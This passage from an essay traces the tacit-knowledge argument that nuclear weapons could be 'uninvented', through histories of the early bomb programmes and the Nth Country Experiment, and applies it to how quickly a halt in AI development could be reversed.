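# Could Nuclear Weapons Be Uninvented, and Could AI? Tacit Knowledge and the Reversibility of Restraint

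## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A common objection to nuclear disarmament is that nobody can uninvent the bomb. According to this objection, even if states dismantled every warhead, the knowledge of how to make new ones would remain in textbooks and archives, so any state that changed its mind could rearm. A group of prominent American scholars of defence and international relations compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". If they were right, states could not rely much on each other's promises to disarm.

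In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The paper is a chapter of MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, and an earlier version appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995. They argued that making a nuclear weapon requires some skill that exists only in people. If enough of that skill died out, a state that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it rather than copy it from records. They called the loss of that much skill uninvention.

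The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Governments or companies that agreed to halt AI development could later resume it, and much of what they would need is already recorded in research papers, code and trained models. How quickly they could reverse a halt would depend on how much unrecorded skill had faded in the meantime.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, such as a formula, an engineering drawing or a computer program, so they can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody could. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, recounts Polanyi's view that scientists can only partly explain what they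 did in an experiment and how they made the many small judgements involved.

The standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride one cannot explain how they do it. Parents teach children to ride by showing them what to do rather than giving them a list of instructions, and the children keep practicing, and falling off, until they can stay on.

The two kinds of knowledge survive differently, and the difference matters for disarmament. Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will outlast anything short of a social catastrophe. A skill decays when a person stops practising it, and is lost when that person dies unless a pupil has learned it. People sometimes recover lost skills, but because they have no sufficient set of instructions, they must work them out again by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention archaeologists who believe they have relearned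 how Stone Age people chipped flint into tools. These archaeologists cannot be sure whether they have the old skill or a new one with similar results.

Riding and flint-chipping are skills of the hand. On the traditional view, science works differently, because any competent scientist is supposed to be able to follow a published method.

### The laser that nobody built from print

The sociologist Harry Collins checked that picture against a real device. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in early 1968 and announced in 1970. It was small and cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members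 at length and later did the same at the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. The laser was convenient to study because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, it was easy to tell when one was working.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. Every laboratory that succeeded after the Canadian one had learned from a laboratory that already had the skill, by visiting it, telephoning it or taking on its staff. Four of the twelve links he drew between laboratories involved somebody moving for a long period.

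Contact did not guarantee success either. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, could not say why and gave up. Much of the difficulty was that people with a working laser did not know which of its features mattered. One laboratory passed on the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that believed this found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked well.

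The study supports only limited conclusions, because Collins did not claim that building the laser from published information was impossible. He noted that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. The laboratories also withheld some information deliberately, since they were competing for grants and prestige. Scientists told him that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Shortly before he wrote, a far fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

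A later case suggests how long such a gap can last. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) described Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how little energy a vibrating crystal loses). Western scientists took twenty years to repeat them, and Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### What someone could write down if they tried

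The electrodes and the secretive hosts are awkward examples of tacit knowledge, because nobody had written the knowledge down but somebody could have. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins therefore divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it tacit.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state with a bit more effort. They have not done so because they keep it secret, assume that everybody knows it or do not realise that it matters.
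- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and a person acquires it by living among those who have it.

According to Chicago Reference's description of the book, riding a bicycle takes both somatic and collective knowledge. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, and riding safely in traffic takes collective knowledge of how other road users behave.

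Taber objects that the relational kind is hardly tacit, since one person knows the thing explicitly and the other is ignorant of it. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, regards it as the key to distinguishing the three kinds. Whatever it is called, the category is useful for thinking about uninvention because it identifies the knowledge that a careful archivist could save. Once somebody had tried a banister rail, a single sentence in a journal would have spared everyone else the machining. A state that wanted to be able to return to a technology could preserve the relational part of its engineers' skill by interviewing them, filming them at work and recording far more than is normally recorded.

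Somatic knowledge is harder to preserve, although a machine can sometimes do the work of the hand or the eye. Collins thinks nobody can ever spell out collective knowledge, because it consists in judging what a particular social setting calls for. Taber doubts even this, suggesting that if people can pick up the cues, somebody could in principle codify them and program them into a machine.

### The argument step by step

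MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote before Collins published this division and speak simply of tacit knowledge. Their argument comes to this:

1. Explicit knowledge alone is not enough to design and produce nuclear weapons. The work also takes specific tacit knowledge.
2. Explicit knowledge that people have spread and stored widely will last.
3. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and teach it to others in person.
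4. A long enough hiatus, meaning a period in which nobody designs or produces the weapons, could therefore let the tacit knowledge die out. They suggest about two generations.
5. Whatever weapons, diagrams and instructions remained would not be enough to copy from, and there is no reason in principle to expect the lost skill to come back more easily than it first came.
6. Therefore, after such a hiatus, a state could still have nuclear weapons again, but in a sense it would have to reinvent them.

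This is a weaker conclusion than the word "uninvention" suggests. The two sociologists accept that much of the explicit knowledge is permanently in the public domain. Their claim is about how much effort rebuilding would take, not whether anyone could do it. They offer two generations as an illustration, introducing it with the word "say" and supporting it with no measurement. Presumably they mean that by then neither the last people to do the work nor anyone they trained would still be around. They leave aside whether such a hiatus is desirable or likely.

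Most of the chapter defends the first premise, that weapons work needs tacit knowledge, with three bodies of evidence. One is the wartime project at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By the spring of 1943 the physics was in good order, and five introductory lectures for new recruits already explained the basic idea of the weapon. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought a bomb would be easy to assemble once the material for it existed. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had guessed that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from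 a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of the surprises were practical engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

The evidence also includes interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer programs had not replaced judgement. The final piece of evidence is how the bomb spread from one country to the next. Even the Soviet and British teams, which began by trying to copy an American design, took longer than the Americans had taken to create it.

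MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. The Los Alamos physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, which other specialists could have written down for them. Weapon designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work, although the computer specialists, who might have had the opposite motive, did not contradict them. Finally, almost every national programme had to produce its own fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a weapon, so the length of a programme does not show how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore do not estimate how many months or years it takes to design a weapon.

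They also consider whether a newcomer can now buy what earlier programmes had to learn, since computers and specialised equipment are for sale. Their test case is Iraq, whose programme had money and imported machines but, in their judgment, too few skilled people.

The evidence as a whole makes it hard to believe that good documents are enough for a quick start, but it doesn't show how much of the missing skill was relational. Teams working from a spy's papers, or from the memories of scientists who had seen only parts of the project, lacked many things that the original engineers could have written down if asked. A state that prepared its records so that it could later rebuild its weapons might do much better than those teams did, though there is little historical evidence of how much better.

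### Why they add materials and interests

Even granting the role of skill, MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons to expect something less than full-scale reinvention after a long hiatus.

The first is that everyone now knows the task is feasible. A child who has watched an older sister ride a bicycle knows it can be done, even after a few falls. Before August 1945 the Soviet Union ran a modest research effort on the bomb. After Hiroshima it made the bomb an all-out priority, partly out of fear and partly because the weapon had been shown to work. Britain's test in 1952 encouraged France in the same way, and China's in 1964 suggested to other developing countries that a country did not have to be among the most industrialised to build the bomb. A later programme can also avoid pursuing several approaches at once, as the Americans had to because they could not know which would succeed.

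If the weapons laboratories closed, people in other industries would still practise related skills. Engineers in civilian nuclear power handle fissile materials and model their behaviour, and other weapons-making skills have commercial and conventional military uses.

A cruder route may also be possible. Every well-documented programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more sophisticated arsenal, so the troubles those programmes had may overstate how hard it would be to build a single crude weapon. Experts disagree about whether a low-skill approach would work. There is no known attempt, and the two authors conclude that they cannot rule out such an approach.

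Lost skill might be easier to regain than it was to gain, because people would know that a bomb can be built and could draw on related industries. A crude but workable way to build a bomb would be a stronger objection to the uninvention argument, because the bomb would then not depend on rare skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore add two further conditions for disarmament rather than relying on the loss of skill alone.

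One is control of fissile material. Making the material has usually taken far more money and staff than designing the weapon, and has been much harder to hide. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Inspectors can also count and guard a material, which they cannot do with a skill. If a state seeking nuclear weapons could buy the material, its lack of skill would be the only remaining barrier, and nobody knows whether that would be enough.

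The other condition is a change in what states want. The paper draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how inventors enlist other people, institutions and objects in support of a new technology. Inventors do this partly by "translating" interests, which means giving people new goals or persuading them that the new device serves the goals they already have. Uninvention would require changing interests in the opposite direction, until governments believed they were safer without the weapons. The paper quotes the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to this effect and adds that verbal persuasion is unlikely to be enough. It also criticizes public policy for having concentrated on materials and neglected skill and interests.

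### Friction, and the time it buys

Once the other two conditions are in place, loss of skill adds delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement and may steady something that would otherwise be unstable. They expect that after a long hiatus, even a state with detailed records of the original work would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal. If that state also had to produce fissile material afresh, in a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, it "begins to be imaginable" that others would detect the attempt before it succeeded.

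One can write the point as an inequality. Let *R* be the reconstitution time, the time a party needs to regain a capability that it has given up. Let *D* be the time that other parties take to notice the attempt, and *A* the time they take to do something effective about it. An agreement is protected against a sudden return as long as

*R* > *D* + *A*.

For this to hold, skill only has to decay enough to make *R* longer than the sum on the right, not vanish entirely. Better monitoring achieves the same result by shortening *D*. The argument includes no figures for any of these quantities. It also omits a drawback of the friction it relies on. If one state secretly kept its specialists in practice while the others let theirs go, the honest states would be slower to rebuild their weapons.

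MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a deliberate policy of letting the skill lapse may seem utopian, but they find an accidental uninvention quite plausible. The nuclear powers would keep their arsenals but stop testing and stop commissioning new designs. The designers who had taken a weapon through to a nuclear test would grow old and die, and their successors would look after ageing weapons of a kind they had never seen tested. The weapons would remain, but fewer people could judge whether they were safe or would work. That would be a poor substitute for disarmament, but it means that a limited measure such as a test ban could erode more capability than the states that signed it intended.

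### Abandoning a technology without forgetting it

Some opponents of nuclear weapons think that getting rid of them doesn't require uninventing them. An essay that Common Dreams published after the release of the film *Oppenheimer* grants that nobody can uninvent the bomb, but argues that societies rarely erase the technologies they stop using. The makers of the Stanley Steamer, a steam-powered car, sold more than ten thousand between 1897 and 1927, and the car is now a museum piece. The hand mortar of the 1600s, a gun for firing grenades, was so likely to kill its user that armies made little use of it, although no treaty banned it. The knowledge of how to make such things remains in libraries, but it does no harm because nobody wants to use it.

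MacKenzie had made a similar argument in the London Review of Books in January 1997. He wrote that technologies most often disappear because the task they served has gone or because something does it better, and he thought the accuracy of new conventional weapons had already made nuclear weapons obsolete to a striking extent. Technologies can also lose their potency when the infrastructure around them fails. A washing machine is useless without electricity, and a nuclear weapon has up to several thousand parts, many of which need regular inspection and replacement. He still held that people could, in a meaningful sense, disinvent the bomb, but his claim about the effect of a hiatus was more cautious than the earlier argument's: after a couple of generations, re-creating the weapons would be "significantly harder than conventional wisdom allows".

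People can give up a technology without forgetting how to make it, as the abandonment argument holds, but the argument's examples are devices that almost nobody had a reason to want back. The Common Dreams essay's case depends on nuclear weapons being "not very useful", and governments that rely on them for deterrence believe the opposite. The fear behind "you can't uninvent the bomb" is that some government will go on wanting it, or will want it again in a crisis, when it would matter a great deal whether the skill still existed. The two accounts complement each other, since abandonment explains how a hiatus might begin and the decay of tacit knowledge explains why it would become harder to end.

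### How a language model is made, and what it would take to resume

Applying the argument to AI requires a rough idea of where the corresponding knowledge is held. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The program produces a whole answer by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers that determine its outcome are called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them.

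A training program sets the model's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. Developers collect and filter an enormous quantity of text, write the training code and start with random weights. The program has the model predict each next fragment in a batch of text, measures the error, calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this cycle for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, is the training compute. Further training on sample answers, and on tasks whose results a program or a person can grade, teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

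| Where the knowledge sits | What is there | Could others copy it without contact? | After a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and results, with gaps | Yes | Lasts |
| Code | The exact procedure for a training run | Yes, given access | Lasts, but may need repair to run on newer machines |
| Data | The text and tasks used in training | Yes, given access | Lasts if someone stores it |
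| Weights | The finished model | Yes, given access | Lasts if someone keeps readable copies |
| People | Judgement about which data to use, which small trials predict a large run, and why a run is failing | Only in part | Fades as people leave the field and die |

"Given access" is a restriction because companies keep much of the code, data and weights of their best models secret. A good part of what outsiders lack is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could tell them but chooses not to.

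An AI model's weights have no close nuclear counterpart. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. A weapon blueprint is only a description, and a stored weapon deteriorates, but a copy of the weights is a working product. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. MacKenzie and Spinardi named tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. Training gets around some of that obstacle because a model can learn from examples what nobody has stated as a rule, and the result is stored in a form that a computer can copy. However, the file does not include the know-how for making a better model.

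Restraint here means a decision or agreement not to build or develop a technology, or to give it up. The reversibility of restraint is how quickly and cheaply a party that has stopped could resume. High reversibility makes a halt easier for a government to accept, because it loses little if it comes to regret the decision, but it also makes the halt harder for others to trust, because the government could easily resume. Uninvention is the least reversible form of restraint, since resuming would mean inventing the technology again.

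How hard it would be to resume AI work depends largely on what a party has kept and what it wants to resume. A company that withdrew a model but kept the weights and the chips could probably have it running again within days. If it had deleted the weights but kept its code, data, chips and staff, it would have to repeat the training, which would take weeks or months. A country in which nobody had trained a large model for forty years might still have the papers and the code, but it would need to find or train people who could get the methods working on whatever computers it then had.

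## Copying the first atomic bomb: the Soviet, British and later programmes

Los Alamos grew from a planned 43 people to a technical staff of about 3,000. If Los Alamos needed most of the extra people to discover facts, a later programme could read the results and manage with far fewer. But if the laboratory needed them for their many practised skills, a later programme would have to find or train such people too.

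In the first half of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos learned that plutonium from the new reactors differed in one crucial respect from the tiny samples they had studied before. In July they abandoned one of their planned bombs, and Oppenheimer had to be persuaded not to resign as director. This was probably the laboratory's biggest shock, but it came from a missing fact, which others could later learn without having to discover it themselves.

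The replacement design drew on a branch of physics that the team knew less well, and their early work on it was too formal and mathematical to get far. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with immense experience of such problems, helped the team. Most of the simple, intuitive understanding reportedly came from discussions with him. The physicists had also assumed that they could buy one major component from the armed forces, but the Army and Navy made nothing suitable, so Los Alamos designed and tested most of it. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. Los Alamos had begun much like a big university physics department, but it became an engineering organisation in which most recruits had one narrow task.

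### Fuchs's plans in Moscow

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, went to Los Alamos with the British mission and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. In the second half of 1945 the plans reached Yuli Khariton, who would lead the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on a bomb of their own but decided to copy the American one. In an interview for Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton recalled that relations with the United States were getting worse and that the American design, unlike theirs, had already worked.

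No member of the Soviet project had worked on the American one, so the team learned about the American design only from documents. It first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the plans arrived. The Americans had taken slightly less time to invent the bomb.

Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, reconstructed the timetable from decrees and memoirs published in Russia after the Soviet collapse. In June 1946 the government ordered a new design bureau, in the town of Sarov, to design the main parts of the bomb by July 1947 and build experimental models by that September. In February 1948 it conceded that the bureau had missed these dates and blamed the novelty of the work and "unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties". The designers had solved all the design problems by January 1949, about eighteen months late. Part of the delay was due to construction, since Sarov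 had little besides a disused monastery and a small munitions factory, and the research laboratories opened only in the spring of 1947. Even after that, the design work took nearly two years, although Khariton already had plans for the bomb.

Khariton asked for 70 people at Sarov, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The scientists knew little about manufacturing, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, to run the engineering. Another senior engineer took over the electrical work.

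The story so far fits the uninvention argument well, but the Soviet project was a poor test of whether written plans are enough, because hardly anybody working on it had access to them. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name, Kurchatov passed on what he had learned by proposing promising lines of research and raising ideas in seminars. The physicists then did the research for themselves. Shamberg adds that most of them found out only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

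The few people who had the plans did not trust them. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the Americans were feeding him false information to make him waste money. Khariton told Higgins that he had sketches but not all the calculations, and that his team redid the sums "to make sure it was not disinformation". The project therefore spent some of the four years checking correct material and some rediscovering things that Kurchatov knew but could not share. A state returning to a technology it had once mastered would have neither problem, because it could trust its own archive and show it to its engineers.

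In other ways the Soviet Union was unusually well placed. Khariton had spent two years at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, one of the world's centres of nuclear physics, and Peter Kapitsa, another leading Soviet physicist, had spent thirteen years there. They brought a good deal of tacit knowledge about nuclear experiments back to the Soviet Union years before anyone thought of a bomb. Researchers in Leningrad had also built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen information because they were already so advanced. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was nearly half the weight of the copy and twice as powerful. They had begun experiments on this design in the spring of 1948, and Khariton and a colleague later wrote that copying the American bomb had delayed it.

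### How much time the plans saved

In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the main credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim in *The Khariton version* (1993). Several other people have tried to estimate how much time the espionage saved, and their estimates are useful because both groups had reputations at stake.

The lowest estimate, a recent one in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, is that Fuchs saved the Soviet programme between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the first Soviet bomb, said one or two years at most in an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, also said one to two years, according to the November 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean added that only about 150 people in the United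 States would know how to make the bomb.

Khariton gave the spies more credit than Flerov or Dean did. He told Higgins that they had brought the first Soviet test forward by "two or three years". That agrees with Carnegie Quarterly's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. In 1946, before Fuchs was caught, the CIA forecast that the first Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953.

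If the plans saved between six months and three years, the project would have taken between four and a half and seven years from 1945 without them, so they cut the time by roughly a tenth to two-fifths. That is a lot of help, but a state with a complete description of a working bomb still had most of the work left to do.

Khariton also maintained that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the amount of experimental work. This need not contradict his estimate of two or three years. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that Kurchatov could follow the Manhattan Project's approach, confident that it would work. His teams repeated most of the work but skipped some of the dead ends.

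### The British and their manual

Unlike the Soviet team, the British could draw on people who had worked at Los Alamos. The British mission there had more than twenty members, spread widely across the laboratory's divisions, and some had played central roles. American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and Britain began its own bomb in 1947, also intending to copy the American design. The veterans had left their written records behind, as their agreement with the Americans required, so they helped to compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs was the most useful of them. His memory was outstanding because he had been memorising the same material for the Soviets, and unlike his colleagues, he had also taken documents with him.

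The British hoped the manual would spare them what they called "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but it saved them much less work than they expected. A plan from November 1944 called for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The first test came in October 1952, after five years, and the team solved some serious problems only at the last moment.

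The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly. They were less sure how to make the components, since nobody had belonged to every division and an engineer can know what a finished part should be like without knowing how to produce it. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium, for example, was sketchy. Only some of the knowledge they lacked was tacit. They had also left behind detailed numerical results and had to repeat the experiments that produced them, which would have been unnecessary if the Americans had been permitted to send the reports.

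The British did not end up with a copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise this because the team felt strongly that it would be safer to make something known to work. But the team changed the design deliberately. The British thought it dangerous for a bomber to take off carrying a complete weapon, and then worried that the original design might go wrong if the crew assembled it in the air. William Penney, who led the project, altered the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951. The episode is better evidence of how a copier's needs can differ from those of the original makers than of whether the British could have built a replica.

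### Dates for six countries

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the successful programmes. The table gives the dates for the six countries that had openly tested a nuclear device by the time they wrote.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | What its designers had from an earlier programme | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing | 1952 |
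| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's plans, but no contact with American designers | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with design | 1968 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Some papers that Soviet designers left behind | 1967 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Unclear; reports of Soviet help | None known by 1995 |

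Every later country took longer than the first to build a bomb, but the dates are not enough to show that hardly any useful knowledge passed from one programme to the next.

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Kurchatov had been leading a modest Soviet effort since 1943, and counting from then would make the Soviet programme six years long. An earlier starting date would also lengthen the American programme. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, dates President Roosevelt's first approval to October 1941 and the first real work to the middle of 1940.

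The countries also differed greatly in money and urgency. The United States was at war and believed, wrongly, that it was racing Germany. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and in 1950 the CIA thought that as many as 460,000 people might be working on the Soviet bomb. In Britain, other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff to the project. French politicians were divided over whether to have a bomb at all, and in 1957 the French project had about 750 staff outside plutonium production, though that figure tripled within two years. China mobilised several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who received basic training in finding and refining uranium. These differences are enough to explain, without tacit knowledge, why a poor country took nine years to do what the richest country in the world did in three by spending freely.

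The list also leaves out every programme that failed or was abandoned, which makes building a bomb look easier than it was for the average country that tried.

Accounts of what the engineers found difficult are better evidence than the dates. In every programme for which details are known, most of the reported problems came from making and assembling parts, and far fewer came from the physics. The help that a programme lacked could be narrow, as it was in China. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but broke its promise to hand over a prototype bomb. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapon designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers, which the Chinese could still read and found useful.

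### Why newcomers' first bombs worked

As far as anybody knows, every country's first nuclear test succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi investigated rumours of an earlier failed test in India, and an informed source told them the rumours were false. If making a bomb depended heavily on skill that only experienced people could pass on, newcomers' first attempts should often have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record counts against a strong version of their thesis.

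Nobody in Collins's study built a TEA laser from written sources alone, but the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal contact with people who had designed one before. A likely reason is that a small laboratory that can't get its laser to work gives up, while a government that badly wants a bomb hires many more engineers. The lack of tacit knowledge therefore made bombs harder to build but did not stop determined states.

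The failures happened in the United States, at a second weapons laboratory that opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952. Staff with clearance could consult Los Alamos's designs and data, and Los Alamos gave some technical help, but relations between the two laboratories were bad and few of the new staff had designed a weapon before. The core of the laboratory was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device remained standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

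Livermore's designers had decided to do something different from Los Alamos, and chose an untried material for their first two devices. The episode is therefore a weaker illustration of what happens without tacit knowledge than Dennis takes it to be. The failures show that a full set of records did not give newcomers the judgement to depart from them safely. Newcomers abroad mostly stayed closer to known designs and spent years testing components before risking a full explosion. Beria, for one, did not want to experiment. Minutes after the Soviet test, he telephoned a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

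Dennis also predicts that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The successful first tests are hard to reconcile with his prediction of more early failures, unless he is counting the many smaller failures before a test. His broader conclusion that missing skill is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper" holds up better.

The later move to hydrogen bombs also seems to count against the thesis. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three; only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less at this stage, and the weapon designers they interviewed seemed more confident about calculating that part of the weapon. But the American figure is misleading, because President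 Truman did not publicly commit the country to a hydrogen bomb until January 1950, and American physicists found a workable approach only in early 1951, less than two years before the test. Each of these countries also had a laboratory full of people who had just built an atomic bomb, so a quick second step is also what one would expect if experience counts for a great deal.

### Designing the bomb and making the material

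The biggest problem with the dates is that they also include the time taken to produce fissile material. Khariton said that building a real device from the American design had first required the country "to create an atomic industry". A programme might wait five years for material while its designers finished in two, or the reverse, and the date of the first test would be the same. The record supports the claim that copying an atomic bomb was far from trivial, but it doesn't show how long the design would take a team that already had the material.

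A few cases partly separate the difficulty of making the weapon from that of producing the fissile material. The Soviet design bureau overran its own deadlines, so at least some of the difficulty lay in the weapon itself. Livermore could draw on the American stock of fissile material from the start and still went two and a half years without a success, though it was attempting new designs.

Pakistan may come closest to a clear case of copying a bomb from a design. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that the Chinese had tested successfully in 1966, but the Pakistanis reportedly still needed several years to master a central part of it. One official said that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis cites later news reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs,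 and he judges that this did little to speed up the programme.

If all of this is true, a country with a proven design and the material for it still took years to acquire the skill. But the report about the uranium relies on a controversial Pakistani scientist's account, and the other claims come from officials of a foreign government that opposed the programme. Pakistan had not tested a bomb when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, so they had no completion date to measure against. Outsiders also do not know how many people worked on the design or how hard their government was pressing them.

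## The Nth Country Experiment and Iraq: written knowledge without experienced people

The histories of national programmes don't separate designing a bomb from making its parts and producing the fissile material. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, whose first two tests had failed eleven years earlier, set up an experiment to study design alone.

American officials at the time worried about what they called the Nth country problem, the prospect that an unknown number of further states would build the bomb. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that in 1963 President Kennedy raised the possibility of 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. How quickly that could happen depended partly on whether a newcomer could work out a design from published sources. After the war, many people had thought of the bomb as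 a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. According to Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, most technical people would have expected understanding to be much harder to pass on than blueprints. MacKenzie and Spinardi later defended a similar view.

### Three physicists and the open literature

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the laboratory's instructions. The laboratory wanted to find out whether a few well-trained people could, with modest effort and no access to classified information, design a credible nuclear explosive powerful enough to matter militarily. It suggested imagining a small country that wanted a handful of bombs to gain influence abroad.

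Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who started in May 1964, and added Robert Selden in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in physics in 1964, on subjects such as the behaviour of liquid helium that had little to do with weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken one for a semester, from a Los Alamos veteran who spent part of an hour reminiscing about the place. At his job interview, Selden tried to show off all the nuclear physics he knew, and found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew. He later learned that the laboratory wanted capable physicists who knew nothing about designing weapons, because those were the people a new nuclear state would have.

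The three could read anything unclassified and ask for computations and experiments. They had to submit each request in writing to a committee of senior Livermore staff, who also replied in writing so that nobody's facial expression would give anything away. The committee did not volunteer information. Dobson and colleagues say it sometimes behaved like the New Englander who, asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists kept a record of possible leaks. Once, a colleague began telling Dobson what had surprised him about hydrogen bombs, and Dobson cut him off and left.

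The laboratory had planned for the experiment to take one year. The physicists handed in their full report in December 1966, after two and a half years of mostly part-time work totaling about three person-years. They kept underestimating how long they would need, and at one point thought they were a month or two from finishing. They had a complete early design by December 1965, and said afterwards that they would have submitted something like it if they had known how long the better one would take. They had also picked the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. The reviewers said a real government might care more about quick results.

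### Would it have worked?

Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory "tested" it hypothetically and gave the designers the results. Censors removed most of the information about how well the design did from the released reports, so historians have had to judge the design from fragments.

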